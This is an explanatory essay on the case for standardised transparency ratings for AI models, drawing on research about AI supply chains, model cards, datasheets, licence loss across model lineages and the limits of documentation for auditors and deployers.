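# The case for standardised transparency ratings as AI developers and deployers grow apart

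## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A transparency rating is a number or grade, assigned under stated rules, that shows how much usable information outsiders can get about an AI model or the organisation behind it. An AI model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, so its code reveals little about whose work and data went into it. Outsiders need records to find that out. Many organisations that rely on AI models did not help build them, so they have only these records to go on. Transparency ratings are meant to measure how good the records are.

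Suppose that in 2019 a retailer downloads a model from an online marketplace to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The model works, other systems come to depend on it, and the retailer still uses it every day in 2025. Then an auditor asks who trained the model and where the training data came from. If the files that came with the model name the engineers and the dataset, and the auditor can trace those names to something checkable, these questions are soon settled. Otherwise, the retailer may have to replace a working model because nobody can vouch for it.

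The retailer and its reviews are only an illustration, but the dates and the auditor come from *Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions* (2019), a short paper by Iain Barclay, Alun Preece and Ian Taylor of Cardiff University and Dinesh Verma of IBM. Marketplaces of this kind already existed when they wrote. They cite one, Acumos, a platform that AT&T and Tech Mahindra had contributed to an open-source foundation the year before. Zhao, Talasila and colleagues (2018), in *Packaging and Sharing Machine Learning Models via the Acumos AI Open Platform*, compare it to an app store. A contributor uploads a trained model, Acumos packs it together with the software it needs, and a customer runs it without knowing anything about machine learning.

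A test by Zhao and colleagues shows why a customer might want a ready-made model. A model trained on 50,000 film reviews from the site IMDB judged Amazon reviews better than a model trained on Amazon reviews, until the second model had about 10,000 labelled examples to learn from. But Zhao and colleagues require contributors to list only a model's function, its category and the format of its inputs and outputs, not its training data or the people involved. They count it as an advantage that contributors can share a model and keep their training data private. The LF AI & Data Foundation's *Acumos AI* page now lists the platform as an archive-stage project, so a customer who got a model there in 2019 could not count on the marketplace to find out where it came from.

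### The argument in five steps

Barclay and his co-authors do not number their steps. Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Organisations increasingly use AI models that they did not build.
2. This reduces what they can find out about where a model came from.
3. They must still answer for the model to auditors, regulators and others.
4. Documentation that travels with the model can fill the gap.
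5. Users need a way to judge that documentation, and a number that everyone understands in the same way provides one.

The conclusion is that a "well understood quantitative transparency rating" will matter more and more as the distance between developers and users grows.

Barclay and colleagues forecast that the distance between developers and deployers will grow. They call this inevitable but give no figures. They claim less about the need to answer to others than the bare list suggests, since they write that knowing little about a model's builders will generally cause no trouble except during inspections, audits and legal challenges. When one of these happens, regulators may have tightened the rules since the model was trained, so that a qualification that everyone accepted in 2019 is no longer enough. Researchers may have discredited the dataset as biased. Somebody may also have tampered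 with it, either by planting corrupt examples (data poisoning) or by posing as many separate contributors (a Sybil attack).

The argument depends most on the step from documentation to a number. One can accept everything before it and still think that the auditor should simply read the documents. Barclay and colleagues answer that a number allows comparison. Users can compare two models before choosing, and companies can treat a low score as a warning against building a critical process on a model. They also hope that rankings will push developers to document their work better. These uses work across organisations only if a score means much the same thing whoever awards it, and Barclay and colleagues concede that theirs did not. They call their criteria subjective and expect different assessors to reach different results for the same system. They hoped to get a universally comparable number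 later, from standard documentation or from measurements that a machine could make.

The formula in the 2019 paper adapts a method for rating how well a manufacturer can see into its own supply chain. The paper applies it only to invented examples with made-up scores. No real models, outside raters or prospective buyers were involved. A year later, in *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models*, Barclay, Taylor and colleagues (2020) scored two real models from public collections: GoogleNet, which classifies images, and DistilBERT, a small language model. They again did the rating themselves. The original paper therefore contains an argument and a proposal, but no evidence that a rating helps anyone choose.

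### Two kinds of distance

The obvious kind of distance is between organisations. One party builds a model, another downloads it, and the two may never communicate. Barclay and colleagues borrow a point from research on digital art. Links on the web run in one direction, so a person who obtains a digital asset learns only what the publisher chose to include at publication. That person has no channel for asking about the rest, and may not even know that anything is missing.

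Developers and deployers can also grow apart over time within a single organisation. A company that has just built a model can ask its engineers anything it needs to know about it. A few years later, those engineers have moved to other projects or employers, nobody has updated the records, and newcomers find gaps that the engineers could once have filled from memory. Building models in-house therefore does not avoid the problem. In one of the 2019 paper's hypothetical scenarios, a purchased model with complete documentation gets a higher rating than an in-house model whose documentation is out of date.

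The retailer has both problems, since its model came from strangers and is six years old. Barclay and colleagues found smaller versions of these problems when they examined their two real models in 2020. The web address meant to show where the GoogleNet copy came from no longer worked. The original release of the Toronto Book Corpus, one of the two text collections used to train DistilBERT, was no longer publicly available, although DistilBERT had appeared only the year before.

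How often old models survive in daily use is harder to establish. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, reports that BERT, a language model from 2018, still draws tens of millions of downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and also found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023. They attribute this to outdated automatic software that keeps loading models without any meaningful use. It is entirely plausible that a model could run unnoticed for years, as in the auditor's case, but download counts are poor evidence that this is common.

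### Developers, deployers and those in between

A developer is an organisation that builds or trains an AI model. A deployer, such as the retailer, is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, whether or not it built the model.

Barclay and colleagues call this role the "user". "Deployer" is later legal usage, and Yesiltuna (2026), in a post for the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces how it entered the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament replaced "user" in the European Commission's draft with "deployer" but kept the definition, arguing that people in the field already used the word and that "user" would clash with other laws. One parliamentary committee also wanted a separate term for people, such as patients, who receive a system's results without operating it. The final text defines a deployer as a person or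 body "using an AI system under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). In the United States, Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on both developers and deployers, but the state replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect (the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

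A downstream provider, an organisation that builds a product on someone else's model, often sits between the developer and the deployer. If the retailer had bought a review-sorting service from a small firm that built it on a large company's language model, the auditor would have to ask about both the firm and the large company. The AI Act defines the term more widely, to include a company that builds a product on its own model. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries on Hugging Face who compress, adapt or repackage the best-known models for other people.

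All these organisations belong to the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network of organisations with relationships that bear on building or deploying AI. One organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The word "chain" is slightly misleading, because the same company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. OpenAI, for instance, does research, supplies models to other firms and deploys its own chatbot.

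### What a transparency rating measures

In this argument, transparency is the extent to which outsiders can learn who made, tested and released a model, and how. Explainability concerns why a model gave a particular output. An explainability tool might show that the word "refund" led the retailer's model to mark a review as unfavourable, but the retailer would still not know whose reviews the model had learned from. Even a perfect record of the training data would not explain why the model marked that review as unfavourable. Barclay and colleagues treat the two as complementary, and an auditor may well want both.

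A transparency rating assesses the information available about a model, not the model's safety or quality, though a high number next to its name may suggest otherwise. If a developer openly records that it collected its training reviews without permission and that its model cannot recognise sarcasm, it deserves a high transparency score, even though the retailer has good reason to look elsewhere. An excellent model with no documentation should get the lowest score. In the 2019 method, the assessor judges the quantity, freshness and accuracy of the information about each contributing node, which means each dataset or person whose contribution counts towards the score. "Accuracy" here means whether that information is correct, not how often the model is. Many other ratings use indicators, which are single questions that an assessor usually marks as met or not met. These too can concern what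 a developer has disclosed without judging the quality of what it describes.

The auditor wants assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence that another party can examine, that a system meets stated requirements. A high transparency rating indicates at best that the evidence needed for assurance is available, not that the system meets those requirements.

### The documents

Barclay and colleagues wrote just after many proposals for documenting AI had appeared in quick succession, and they expected assessors to use whichever documents a developer supplied. Some of the proposals would help the retailer's auditor much more than others.

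The best known is the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. It names the developer and gives the model's intended uses, test results and limits. The paper called for separate test results for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type, because developers had released face-analysis systems that worked much worse for some groups than for others. The template is less strict about training data, which has its own section but with a note that it "may not be possible to provide in practice". An auditor who asks where the data came from could therefore receive a properly completed model card that doesn't include this information.

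A datasheet comes closer. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it, including who paid for the work and whether the people in the data consented. Gebru and colleagues caution that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and that they did not design it for tracking where data came from. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and get full information, which makes a datasheet useful but hard to score.

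The Cardiff and IBM group proposed tracking origins with a bill of materials, which in manufacturing is the list of parts that go into a product. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019) adapted it to data in *Towards Traceability in Data Ecosystems using a Bill of Materials Model*. For an AI model, it is a structured list of the datasets, components and people that contributed. The list can have several levels, since one component may consist of others, and this suits a model built on an earlier model. Software companies already use such lists to find outdated components after someone discovers a security flaw. A bill of materials contains little explanation, but it can point to a datasheet or a model card for each item, and of all these documents it is where an auditor can most directly find answers to the two questions.

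Other documents describe a whole service or product. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM started from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a written assurance from the supplier that its product meets a standard. Such declarations are common in telecommunications and transport, and are often voluntary. Unlike certification by an outside body, they rely on tests the supplier runs itself. A FactSheet is the same kind of declaration for an AI service, which may combine several models. Arnold and colleagues wanted a standard format, which they compared to the nutrition label on food, because data scientists build these services and ordinary software developers buy them.

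System cards also cover the whole system, meaning the model and its data, interface and safeguards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea. The argument is that risk arises in the system as a whole, so a document about the model alone will miss some of it. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their leading models. Microsoft publishes similar "Transparency Notes", and Google relies mainly on model cards. These documents have no common structure or format, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect to confuse organisations trying to compare products.

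## Are developers and deployers growing further apart, and what is lost between them?

Barclay and his co-authors expected the distance between developers and deployers to grow, but gave no figures. Figures now exist, although most measure something slightly different. There is good evidence that more organisations use models built elsewhere, but much less evidence that each of them is further removed from the builder than a user was in 2019.

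Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe how the work of building AI came to be divided among organisations. At first, a single organisation, often a single researcher, collected the data, trained the model and tested it. Then researchers began to share large datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, and to hire online workers to label new ones. They also learned to adapt an existing model to a new task instead of training one from scratch. After 2022, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT made this affordable for ordinary businesses. Surveys cited in the paper put the share of businesses using AI in their operations between 35% and 67%. That range is too wide to give a precise estimate, and it doesn't show how many firms built their own models, though general-purpose models appeal to customers because they don't have to train one themselves.

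Software code gives a more direct count. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that use popular models from Hugging Face. The search confirmed 136,375 entries using 6,999 models, an average of about twenty per model.

### A map of who supplies whom

Cen and colleagues built a program that maps the AI supply chain from public documents. They started with 36 developers of large models, from OpenAI and Google to smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha. For each month since November 2022, the program searches Google for each company's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". It saves the pages it finds, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model goes through each page twice and lists every relationship between two organisations, with its type, its direction and a supporting passage.

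By the end of October 2026 the program had processed more than 13,000 documents. Cen and colleagues merged variant names, removed relationships such as competition, and dropped every organisation that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against the original pages. Forty-five were right on every point they checked, four had sources they could not check, and one listed an established relationship as a proposal.

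One of the links on the map runs from OpenAI to ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. ByteDance licenses OpenAI's language models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which makes Microsoft an intermediary between the developer and the company using the models. The map shows this as one direct link, and Microsoft appears only in the written description.

Elsewhere, the map can make a chain look longer than it is. ByteDance also supplies its own language model, Seed, for the dashboard system of the car brands Omoda and Jaecoo. The arrows on the map therefore lead from OpenAI to ByteDance to a car in Southeast Asia, but the record contains no evidence that anything made by OpenAI reached the driver.

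A count of documented links does not measure the length of chains. A developer with a thousand direct customers would produce a thousand links and no chain longer than one step. The count also includes investments, lawsuits and regulation, and it adds a new link for each month in which a relationship is documented. Documents show Microsoft and OpenAI connected by investment in 48 months, by partnership in 47 and by the supply of products or services in 39, so this pair alone accounts for at least 134 of the 37,472 links.

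The numbers of organisations and links on the map in each three-month period rose steadily up to June 2026, and fastest between late 2024 and early 2025, though some of that growth may reflect more news about AI. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the recorded ties between companies, and this concentration has increased since the end of 2023 by two of the three measures that Cen and colleagues use. This looks more like a growing number of companies connecting to a few large suppliers than like supply chains getting longer. Small deployers are mostly missing from the map because the search starts from large developers and depends on public announcements. For example, a retailer that downloads a model to sort its reviews, without announcing it, would not appear.

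### How long are the chains?

Open models, which anyone can download and change, provide better evidence of how long the chain from developer to deployer is. People can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), quantise it (store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware), attach a small trained add-on called an adapter, or merge several models into one. Contributors to Hugging Face can record which model they started from, and researchers call the original the parent and the new version its child.

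Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected these records in February 2026 for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They connected 685,139 models, of which 61,386 were base models with no recorded parent, so there were about ten adapted versions for every base model. Only 29,286 models, about 4%, were both a child and a parent, which suggests that most lines of descent are short. This evidence is not conclusive, because one model in the middle of a line can have thousands of children.

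*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) built family trees of models and counted, among fine-tuned models, 191,072 pairs of parent and child, 40,922 lines of three generations and 10,965 lines of four. Each model has only one parent in these trees, so each line ends in a different model. This means about one fine-tuned model in five had a grandparent, and about one in seventeen had a great-grandparent. Some lines are longer. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, although only two of its eighteen direct children had descendants.

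So most recorded chains of open models are short, though a minority are long. The actual chains are probably somewhat longer, because contributors don't always name the parent model and the records stop before the downstream provider or deployer who finally uses the model. Neither study compares chain lengths across years, so neither can show that the typical chain has grown.

The suppliers of models have clearly changed. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Three of the groups that repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. The retailer would now be more likely than before to get a model from a private individual, or from a group that had only converted someone else's work.

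### Developers and deployers that move closer

Some companies are instead bringing development and deployment together. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) considers vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of the chain, as one of three forms the market could take. The map by Cen and colleagues contains real examples. xAI develops the Grok model, which powers several features on the social network X. In March 2025 xAI bought X, so the developer and deployer became one company.

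Others have stayed separate but work together directly. The French bank BNP Paribas has a multi-year partnership with the developer Mistral AI that includes joint development and research. ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, went further in September 2025, investing €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11% and a seat on the committee that advises on its strategy. The two companies also agreed to explore uses of AI across ASML's products and operations. ASML can presumably learn a lot about where Mistral's models come from.

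These cases show that developers and deployers don't have to grow further apart, although Barclay and colleagues called this inevitable. They don't show how common such arrangements are. The customers in them are also very large, and a retailer that just wants its reviews sorted will not get a seat on a developer's committee.

Even a deployer who deals directly with the developer may lack information about a model. Longpre and colleagues examined 2,875 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data was both disclosed and available. By 2025 this had fallen below 40%, and 43% of downloads went to models whose developers disclosed nothing about their training data. These figures reflect which models people choose as well as what developers publish. A deployer who gets a model with no such disclosure straight from its developer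 knows no more about the training data than someone three steps down the chain. The case for better documentation therefore does not depend on chains getting longer.

### How far upstream can an organisation see?

*AI Supply Chains*, by Hopkins and colleagues, uses a graph to describe what longer chains add to this problem. Each dataset or model is a point, and an arrow runs from it to everything made with it. An organisation normally knows the components it used itself and may know what went into those, but it rarely knows the whole graph. Hopkins and colleagues express this as a limit of *m* steps. If *m* is 1, the organisation can see only the immediate inputs to its model. Connections among components more than *m* steps upstream are hidden interactions.

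Suppose the retailer takes a general language model and fine-tunes it on labelled reviews bought from a data company. The retailer knows about both purchases, but doesn't know that the language model had already learned from a public collection of reviews, or that the data company copied many of its reviews from the same collection. The model has therefore already seen some of the fine-tuning data, and the finished model may be overconfident about reviews of that kind. Even if each supplier described its own product honestly, the retailer would have no reason to check for the overlap.

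The retailer also cannot work backwards from the finished model. Parts of many products remain recognisable after assembly, but training mixes the contributions together, and different combinations of data and models can lead to the same behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup rather than a Lego construction.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) called the limit of this view the "accountability horizon". Cen and colleagues explain it as the limited view organisations have of the supply chain beyond their contractual partners. The horizon depends on business relationships as much as on technology. The retailer can question the firm it pays, but it has no contract with that firm's supplier and may not even know the supplier's name. Years later, it may also struggle to question the employees who chose the model, if they have left.

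System prompts are a good example. These are standing instructions that a chatbot normally runs under, and they take priority over what the user types. The developer writes some, and companies that build on the model can add more. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that each company sees only its own additions, while the user generally sees none. Possibly nobody can read the full instructions. Microsoft suggests wording for its customers that tells the model to treat its rules as "confidential and permanent".

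Neumann and colleagues tested whether these hidden layers matter. They gave six commercial language models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The models' descriptions of people were consistently more biased when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater for larger models. Like any other customer, the researchers could write their own system prompts but could not read the developers' underlying ones.

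Better disclosure would solve only part of this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may not hear of a risk that arose upstream: the supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons; it may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from a combination of components and appear only when somebody uses the system. Requiring suppliers to publish more would help in the first case but not the second, and in the third the risk will be visible only to somebody who examines the components together. Developers also lack information, because they know their models' weaknesses but not what every deployer will do with them. The paper makes a legal argument and does not measure how often each case occurs, but it suggests a limit to what even excellent documents can achieve.

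### Can errors grow along a chain?

Besides failing to arrive, information may get worse as it passes between companies, and Hopkins and colleagues have a mathematical result about one kind of information. Their example is hiring. One company's software reads a scanned CV, a second company's extracts the relevant text, a third's estimates the candidate's quality, and the employer's own tool recommends whether to hire. When a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, the employer can examine only its own tool, so it has to rely on its suppliers to explain the rest.

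An explanation here is a set of numbers showing how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The numbers come from approximating the model as a straight line near one applicant's data. LIME, a widely used method, estimates them by making many small changes to the input and recording the resulting outputs. The estimate always contains some error, and reducing that error can take hundreds or thousands of queries to the model.

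Each company in the chain combines its supplier's explanation with an explanation of its own model and passes the result on. The correct way to combine them is the chain rule from calculus, which means multiplying them. Suppose that, in a line of *d* models, the explanation of the most upstream model has an expected squared error of *e*. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

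C^(d−1) × e + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2)).

*C* is the factor by which a hand-over can multiply the error it receives, and *K* is the new error it can add. If *e* and *K* are 1 and *C* is 2 (invented values), the limit is 15 for four models and 255 for eight. This is the exponential growth described in the theorem, but it depends on *C*. If *C* is one half, the limit is 1.9 for four models and just below 2 for eight.

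The formula gives an upper limit rather than a forecast. Hopkins and colleagues show that the limit is tight, so no lower general limit is possible under their assumptions. They assume that the models form a single line and behave smoothly, and that each company's errors are random, average out to zero and are unrelated to errors further upstream. The theorem therefore covers honest imprecision, but not a supplier that slants its explanations in its own favour.

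Hopkins and colleagues simulated supply chains that are wide as well as deep, in which each model has several suppliers and each supplier has several of its own. They trained small neural networks on artificial data with twelve features and ran 50 trials of 100 inputs each, varying the depth and width of the chain. For every input, they compared an explanation assembled from the suppliers' explanations with one computed directly, as if a single company had access to the whole system.

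The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain became deeper or wider. The average squared difference between them also grew for typical inputs and for the worst tenth, but seemed to shrink very slightly for the best tenth. Hopkins and colleagues then asked how much an applicant would have to change to reverse the decision. Applicants who followed the assembled explanation consistently had to change more. In a real chain, that could mean acquiring qualifications they did not need.

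The simulation supports the theorem but cannot show how large the problem is in practice. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that their training conditions may not be realistic, and say they could have run the experiment on untrained models. A company could avoid the problem by querying all the upstream models itself, though they estimate that this could raise its costs by several orders of magnitude.

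Both results concern explanations of individual predictions. Hopkins and colleagues add that the results imply caution about passing on information "of any kind", but they did not study documentation, so applying the theorem to model cards or datasheets is an inference. The theorem may not fully apply to these documents, because each company has to recalculate an explanation but can copy a datasheet word for word. Documents are also more likely to lose facts through omission than through accumulated rounding.

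Omission can still have a similar effect. If each hand-over dropped a fifth of the facts, about half would remain after three. But a deployer with a working link to the original datasheet can skip the hand-overs, so the length of the chain makes no difference. The amount of documentation actually lost would have to be measured.

### What happens to licences and model cards?

Licences are the easiest information to follow because they are short labels that researchers can compare from one stage to the next. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it, and then to an application on GitHub that uses the model.

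One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, appears in 1,656 of the applications. Its label gives the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people reuse the model with few restrictions. A programmer who looks only at the label won't see the licences of the 21 training datasets listed on the model's page. Nine of those datasets have no licence, so by default their creators keep all rights. Three more have share-alike licences, which require anyone who builds on the data to pass on the same terms.

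Jewitt and colleagues found that 62.3% of the chains include at least one item with no declared licence. In 88.8% of chains where the dataset has none, the model trained on it has one. Among chains where every item has a licence, 15,678 began with a share-alike dataset, but the share-alike terms reached the application in only 739 (4.7%). Every type of licence that imposes obligations survived in less than 7% of chains.

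Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, survived in 95.1% of cases. An application's licence may match its dataset's by coincidence, though, because programmers often choose permissive licences for their own work.

StarCoder, a model that generates computer code, has a type of licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 omit these terms. A company that adopts one of those 314 could break the original terms without having seen them.

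The Books3 dataset shows how expensive missing information can be. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet circulated under the permissive MIT licence. Developers trained models on it, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA, and released them under their own terms. Users had no indication that no one had obtained the rights to the books. Anthropic later settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, in a settlement approved in July 2026. The court had held that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not.

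The ruling is also a reason to interpret the survival rates carefully. Jewitt and colleagues compared labels rather than legal positions, and a term can disappear from a label without anyone having broken an obligation. Even then, the next user will not receive that information about the model's origins.

Licences stay the same much more often when one model descends from another. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 such cases and found that the licence changed in about 15%. Most changes were from restrictive terms to freer ones. For instance, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on an adapted model to include a copy of the agreement. When the licence label on a Gemma descendant changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement.

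Model cards contain far more information than licences and lose more of it when a model is adapted. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. Around 30% of adapted models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that a program filled in a template. Length is only a rough guide to content, since a child's card may reasonably describe only what changed if readers can find the parent's card for the rest. Automatically generated cards are more worrying because they are unlikely to explain why somebody chose certain data or what the new version does badly.

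Other records survive almost intact. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), child models keep on average 98.2% of the types of technical setting in their parents' configuration files and 88.4% of the parents' tags, the short labels that help people search the site. This is evidence that adaptation does not strip away everything. But software needs the configuration file to run the model, so people who adapt a model have every reason to keep it, and an auditor cannot learn from it who collected the training data. The contrast suggests that information survives when a program needs it or copies it automatically, and tends to disappear when a person has to write it out again.

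The findings on dataset licences probably come from the better-documented part of the supply chain. Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models whose contributors had listed the training datasets in the structured information on Hugging Face, which is the case for only 7.1% of models there. Some of the others may name their data in the text of a model card. For many of the rest, the retailer's auditor could follow the chain back to the original developer and still find no record of the training data.

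## What does documentation have to assure, and to whom?

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that listens to consultations and drafts a summary for the patient's record. A small firm built the tool by fine-tuning a large developer's language model on consultation records from two other hospitals. The tool's documentation includes the sentence "The tool omits a prescribed drug from fewer than 1% of summaries". The hospital and the figure are invented.

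The hospital can treat that claim as more than advertising only if there is evidence for it and someone can check the evidence. The evidence might be a test report that gives the number of consultations, where they took place, which version of the tool the firm tested and who compared the summaries with the recordings. The person checking needs access to the report, the skill to judge it and ideally a way to repeat the test. Nobody could check a vaguer claim, such as "highly accurate", because no test result could contradict it.

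A well-supported claim may still not answer the hospital's question. If the firm tested the tool only on consultations from the two other hospitals, and the buying hospital sees many patients through interpreters, the rate of omissions there could be well above 1%. The underlying language model raises a similar problem. In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) warn that a developer's safeguards may stop working after fine-tuning. They advise downstream users to run their own tests of safety, fairness and privacy rather than rely on the safety properties that the upstream developer documented. The developer's system card could therefore be entirely accurate and still give the hospital little assurance about the tool.

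### Who needs to know what?

Different people will read the tool's documentation for different reasons, and the answers they need are spread along the supply chain.

| Reader | What they need to know | Who holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer (the hospital's purchasing and safety staff) | How well the tool works for patients like theirs, and what happens when the underlying model changes | The firm has its test results and the developer knows about model updates, but only the hospital can test the tool on its own patients |
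| Clinicians | What the tool tends to omit or invent, and when to go back to the recording | The firm knows the errors it found in testing; clinicians will discover others |
| Auditor | Who trained each part, on what data and with whose permission, and which version was running on a given day | The developer for the language model, the firm for the fine-tuning, the two other hospitals for permission to use their records, and the buyer for its own logs |
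| Regulator | Whether the tool meets the law, who is responsible for each part, and what has gone wrong | Each organisation for its own part |
| Patients | Whether the tool is recording them, where the recording goes and whether they can refuse | The hospital, which may have to ask the firm and the developer where recordings go |

The accountability horizon applies here too. The buyer has no contract with the two other hospitals, so the auditor's question about permission to use their records has to go through the firm.

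Readers also need different kinds of document. Winecoff and Bogen note that technical reports on models such as GPT-4 can run to more than 50 pages of dense language, which suits AI researchers. A clinician with ten minutes per patient needs a few lines about likely errors. The technical files the EU's AI Act requires for regulators will probably lack the practical details a deployer needs to fit a system into its own software.

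### Why is useful documentation hard to write?

Hind, Houde and colleagues at IBM studied this in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), published the same year as Barclay and colleagues' argument. They interviewed six data scientists and asked nine developers at the company to write FactSheets for their own models, imagining a marketplace where strangers would compare and choose models. The developers started from a sample FactSheet with 39 questions. Six of them later tried a ten-question version and still found the task difficult and slow.

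Some had already forgotten important details. In one case, it took several hours over two days to work out how a data scientist had altered the training data, even though the dataset was small (1,000 rows and 25 columns) and the data scientist was still available to help. Barclay and colleagues expected such gaps to open up over years, as staff leave, but they can evidently start much sooner.

Most of the developers assumed that bias would not affect their model, so they answered that questions about it did not apply. In some cases, further questioning revealed that it might. A hospital reading "not applicable" could not tell whether the developer had investigated bias or dismissed it with little thought.

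The developers also struggled to guess what their readers would want to know. Hind and colleagues thought this problem might be especially serious for models in shared catalogues. They found two exceptions, in human resources and financial services. The human resources team updated its models for staff retention and salaries every year, and a known group of people had to approve them, so the writers knew whom they were writing for.

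IBM later tested a method in which the people in charge of a FactSheet first ask its likely readers what they need, then ask the model's builders what they can supply, and only then draw up a template. The builders fill it in, and the readers judge whether it would help them in their work. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) followed a healthcare AI organisation that used the method for three months on four models. One model, already in its 21st version, predicted the relative risk of death during a hospital stay. The researchers interviewed 16 people, including data scientists, a regulatory specialist, a database administrator and customers.

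The staff had no training in designing for users, but they could follow the method, and they produced a template that met their readers' particular needs and could be reused for other models. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and IBM researchers were evaluating IBM's own method. The team had by then finished FactSheets for only two of the four models, so only those two had readers to interview, and no patients took part. The method also requires writers to talk to readers. The small firm could do that with the hospital, but a developer whose model has thousands of customers could not talk to all of them.

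Piorkowski and colleagues conclude that no single template can serve every reader. This complicates the case for ratings, because documents are easiest to compare when they share a format. Winecoff and Bogen likewise write that tailored documents can cover a particular system's risks but are harder to compare, while standard ones may miss important details.

According to the research that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, organisations also seldom reward staff for writing good documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it, and the people who write it often don't benefit from it. Some writers copy text from another system's documentation or leave questions blank.

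### Does documentation help the people who read it?

Winecoff and Bogen collected 37 proposed methods for documenting AI and found that only eight came with empirical evidence to guide their design, use or evaluation. In most cases, the inventors of a method had tested it by documenting a real or imaginary system themselves. Winecoff and Bogen also reviewed 21 empirical studies and describe the support for documentation's supposed benefits as mixed.

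One of these studies gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, and gave some of them documentation for the data. Those with documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, though the others often recognised the problems once the researcher pressed them. Both groups had difficulty working out what to do. In the hospital, a good document might alert the safety staff to the missing interpreters, but they would still have to decide whether to run more tests, restrict the tool or not buy it.

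Other studies found that many practitioners look at documentation only briefly, then arrange a meeting to ask about the rest. This works when the builders are in the same organisation, but Winecoff and Bogen note that it is usually difficult, if not impossible, when another organisation built the model. The hospital therefore depends on documents far more than the people in many of these studies did, and a document that works well as the start of a conversation may not meet its needs.

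### What do published model cards contain?

The small firm would probably begin with whatever the developer had published. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and recorded whether each card covered each of eleven topics in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards included the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% included something on safety testing and about 60% on bias or uses to avoid, though the material on safety and bias was often superficial. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's workings.

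According to the paper, safety-related topics often fall below 50%, but of the percentages in its text, only the one for interpretability does. The difference in depth probably matters more to the hospital than the difference in presence. A card that mentions safety testing in one sentence counts as covering the topic but contains no evidence that anyone could check.

These figures are much better than an earlier finding, cited by Winecoff and Bogen, that fewer than 30% of public model cards contained evaluation results. Practice may have improved, but the figures may also measure different things, since a card can name a metric without giving a result. The choice of cards also matters, because Mamirov and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of model types and sizes, and 100 cards are a tiny fraction of those on Hugging Face, many of which are short or automatically generated.

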